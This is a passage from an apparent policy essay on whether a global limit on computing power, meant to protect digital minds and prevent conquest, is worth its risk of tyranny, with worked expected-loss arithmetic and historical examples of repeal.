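Expiry dates force a limit's supporters to defend it again, but legislators can keep extending the limit or make it permanent. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until 2020, when they lapsed. A limit that is still needed could also lapse. If a limit came up for renewal every twenty years and had a 95% chance of passing each time, it would have less than an 8% chance of lasting a thousand years. For minds that run a thousand times faster than humans, the twenty calendar years between votes would feel like 20,000 years.

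The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving. A global limit can't simply include a right to leave, because a sadist could then take his victims beyond its reach. But it could let people choose among several enforcers of the same ban on torment, so that the ban would still apply to anyone who left an abusive host.

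Inspectors would also have less to abuse if they learned only whether a computer complied. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure processors might make this possible for rules about quantities. It is much harder for rules about suffering, partly because cruel owners might be rare. If there were 10,000 of them among ten billion owners, a test that wrongly accused only 0.1% of innocent owners would produce about ten million false alarms, or a thousand for every offender. Somebody would have to look inside those computers to find out which alarms were real, so even a yes-or-no test would expose the private lives of millions of people unless its error rate were far lower.

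### The repeal dilemma

If the parties to a global limit on computing power can repeal it, the limit cannot guarantee anything about the long run, whatever safeguards it has. Removing their power to repeal it would make the limit itself a lock-in, and any mistake in it may then last as long as the enforcers do.

Even a small chance of repeal each century adds up over very long periods. A limit with a 1% chance of repeal each century has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a chance of repeal below about 0.007% per century, which would mean people were almost unable to change it.

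Yet a limit that isn't guaranteed to last could still be worth having. The one in this example would protect digital minds from torment for 10,000 years on average, and a later repeal wouldn't undo that. But if a limit guards against something that needs to happen only once, such as a conquest or vacuum decay, a single lapse may be enough to lose everything the limit was protecting. Bostrom's black balls are of this kind, and they provide the best reason to make a limit permanent, whereas a rule about torment or wages can do most of its good even if it can be repealed.

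Some designs fall between these two possibilities. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that is stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its enforcers would defeat coups and resist bribery but obey a genuine vote to abolish the limit. This would prevent accidental or forced repeal while letting people change their minds. It would also require rules about who can vote, since a faction that could copy itself could otherwise win any referendum.

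Drafters could also make some parts of a limit harder to repeal than others. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that weakens its guarantee of human dignity, while parliament can change most other provisions by a two-thirds vote. Even this guarantee isn't quite permanent, because the German people could adopt a new constitution. A global limit might set a very high threshold for repealing a ban on deliberate torture but let a simple majority adjust caps on hardware, which depend on technology and soon go out of date.

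A limit might need to last only through a dangerous period, perhaps until people know which digital minds can suffer or until rivals have divided the stars. It would then last decades or centuries instead of millions of years. But this would work only if the danger is also temporary, because settlers who left after the limit ended could privately create the extreme suffering it was meant to prevent. Settlers who left earlier would have to carry its rules with them.

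### Expected losses with and without a limit

Premise 4 depends on comparing expected losses. Let a good future be worth 100 units. Let *H* be the expected loss from suffering, waste and exploitation without a limit, and *e* the fraction of that loss that the limit prevents. Let *b* be the chance of a permanent tyranny without the limit, *a* the amount by which the limit raises that chance, and *D* the loss if a tyranny occurs. Let *c* be the loss from stagnation and error under the limit.

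- Expected loss without a limit: *H* + *bD*.
- Expected loss with a limit: (1 − *e*)*H* + (*b* + *a*)*D* + *c*.

The limit is better when *eH* is greater than *aD* + *c*. The existing risk of tyranny, *b*, appears on both sides and cancels out, so only the change that the limit makes to it matters. (Simply adding the losses counts some of them twice, since a future already lost to tyranny can't also be lost to a race, but this makes little difference when the probabilities are small.)

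The starting case uses *H* = 10, *e* = 50%, *b* = 5%, *a* = 2%, *D* = 100 and *c* = 1. These numbers are invented, although 5% happens to match Caplan's estimate for a thousand years. Each later row changes one of them.

| Change from the starting case | Loss without a limit | Loss with a limit | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 13 | Limit |
| The limit prevents only 25% of the harm | 15 | 15.5 | No limit |
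| The limit adds 5 percentage points to the risk of tyranny | 15 | 16 | No limit |
| Tyranny loses 300 units because it is full of suffering | 25 | 27 | No limit |
| Stagnation and error cost 4 units | 15 | 16 | No limit |
| The harms without a limit are only 2 units | 7 | 9 | No limit |
| The harms without a limit are 30 units | 35 | 23 | Limit |
| The limit *reduces* the risk of tyranny by 1 percentage point | 15 | 10 | Limit |

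In the starting case, the limit stops being worthwhile once it adds more than 4 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Few people could say with confidence whether a given design would add 2 points or 6, so anyone who starts with estimates close to these should not be very sure whether the limit is worthwhile.

Other parts of the debate suggest quite different figures. In the earlier example of one cruel owner in a million, *H* is about 0.1 for someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally. Even a perfect limit with no other drawbacks would then do more harm than good if it raised the risk of tyranny by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A ten-way race that wasted most of the reachable stars would make *H* far larger. A limit on launches would also be less intrusive, so *a* would probably be smaller.

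Giving suffering more weight doesn't automatically favour a limit, because a tyrant can torment people too. In the same example, counting suffering a hundred times as heavily as happiness would raise *H* from 0.1 to 10. But if a tyranny spent one part in 100,000 of all computing power on punishments as intense as the sadists' torment, the same weighting would raise *D* from 100 to 200.

The sign of *a* is also uncertain. Caplan would expect any step towards global enforcement to make tyranny more likely. But a limit that stopped one power from outgrowing all the others would remove one way a tyranny could begin. The sign depends on whether a would-be tyrant would find it easier to capture the enforcers or to defeat rivals who had no enforcers.
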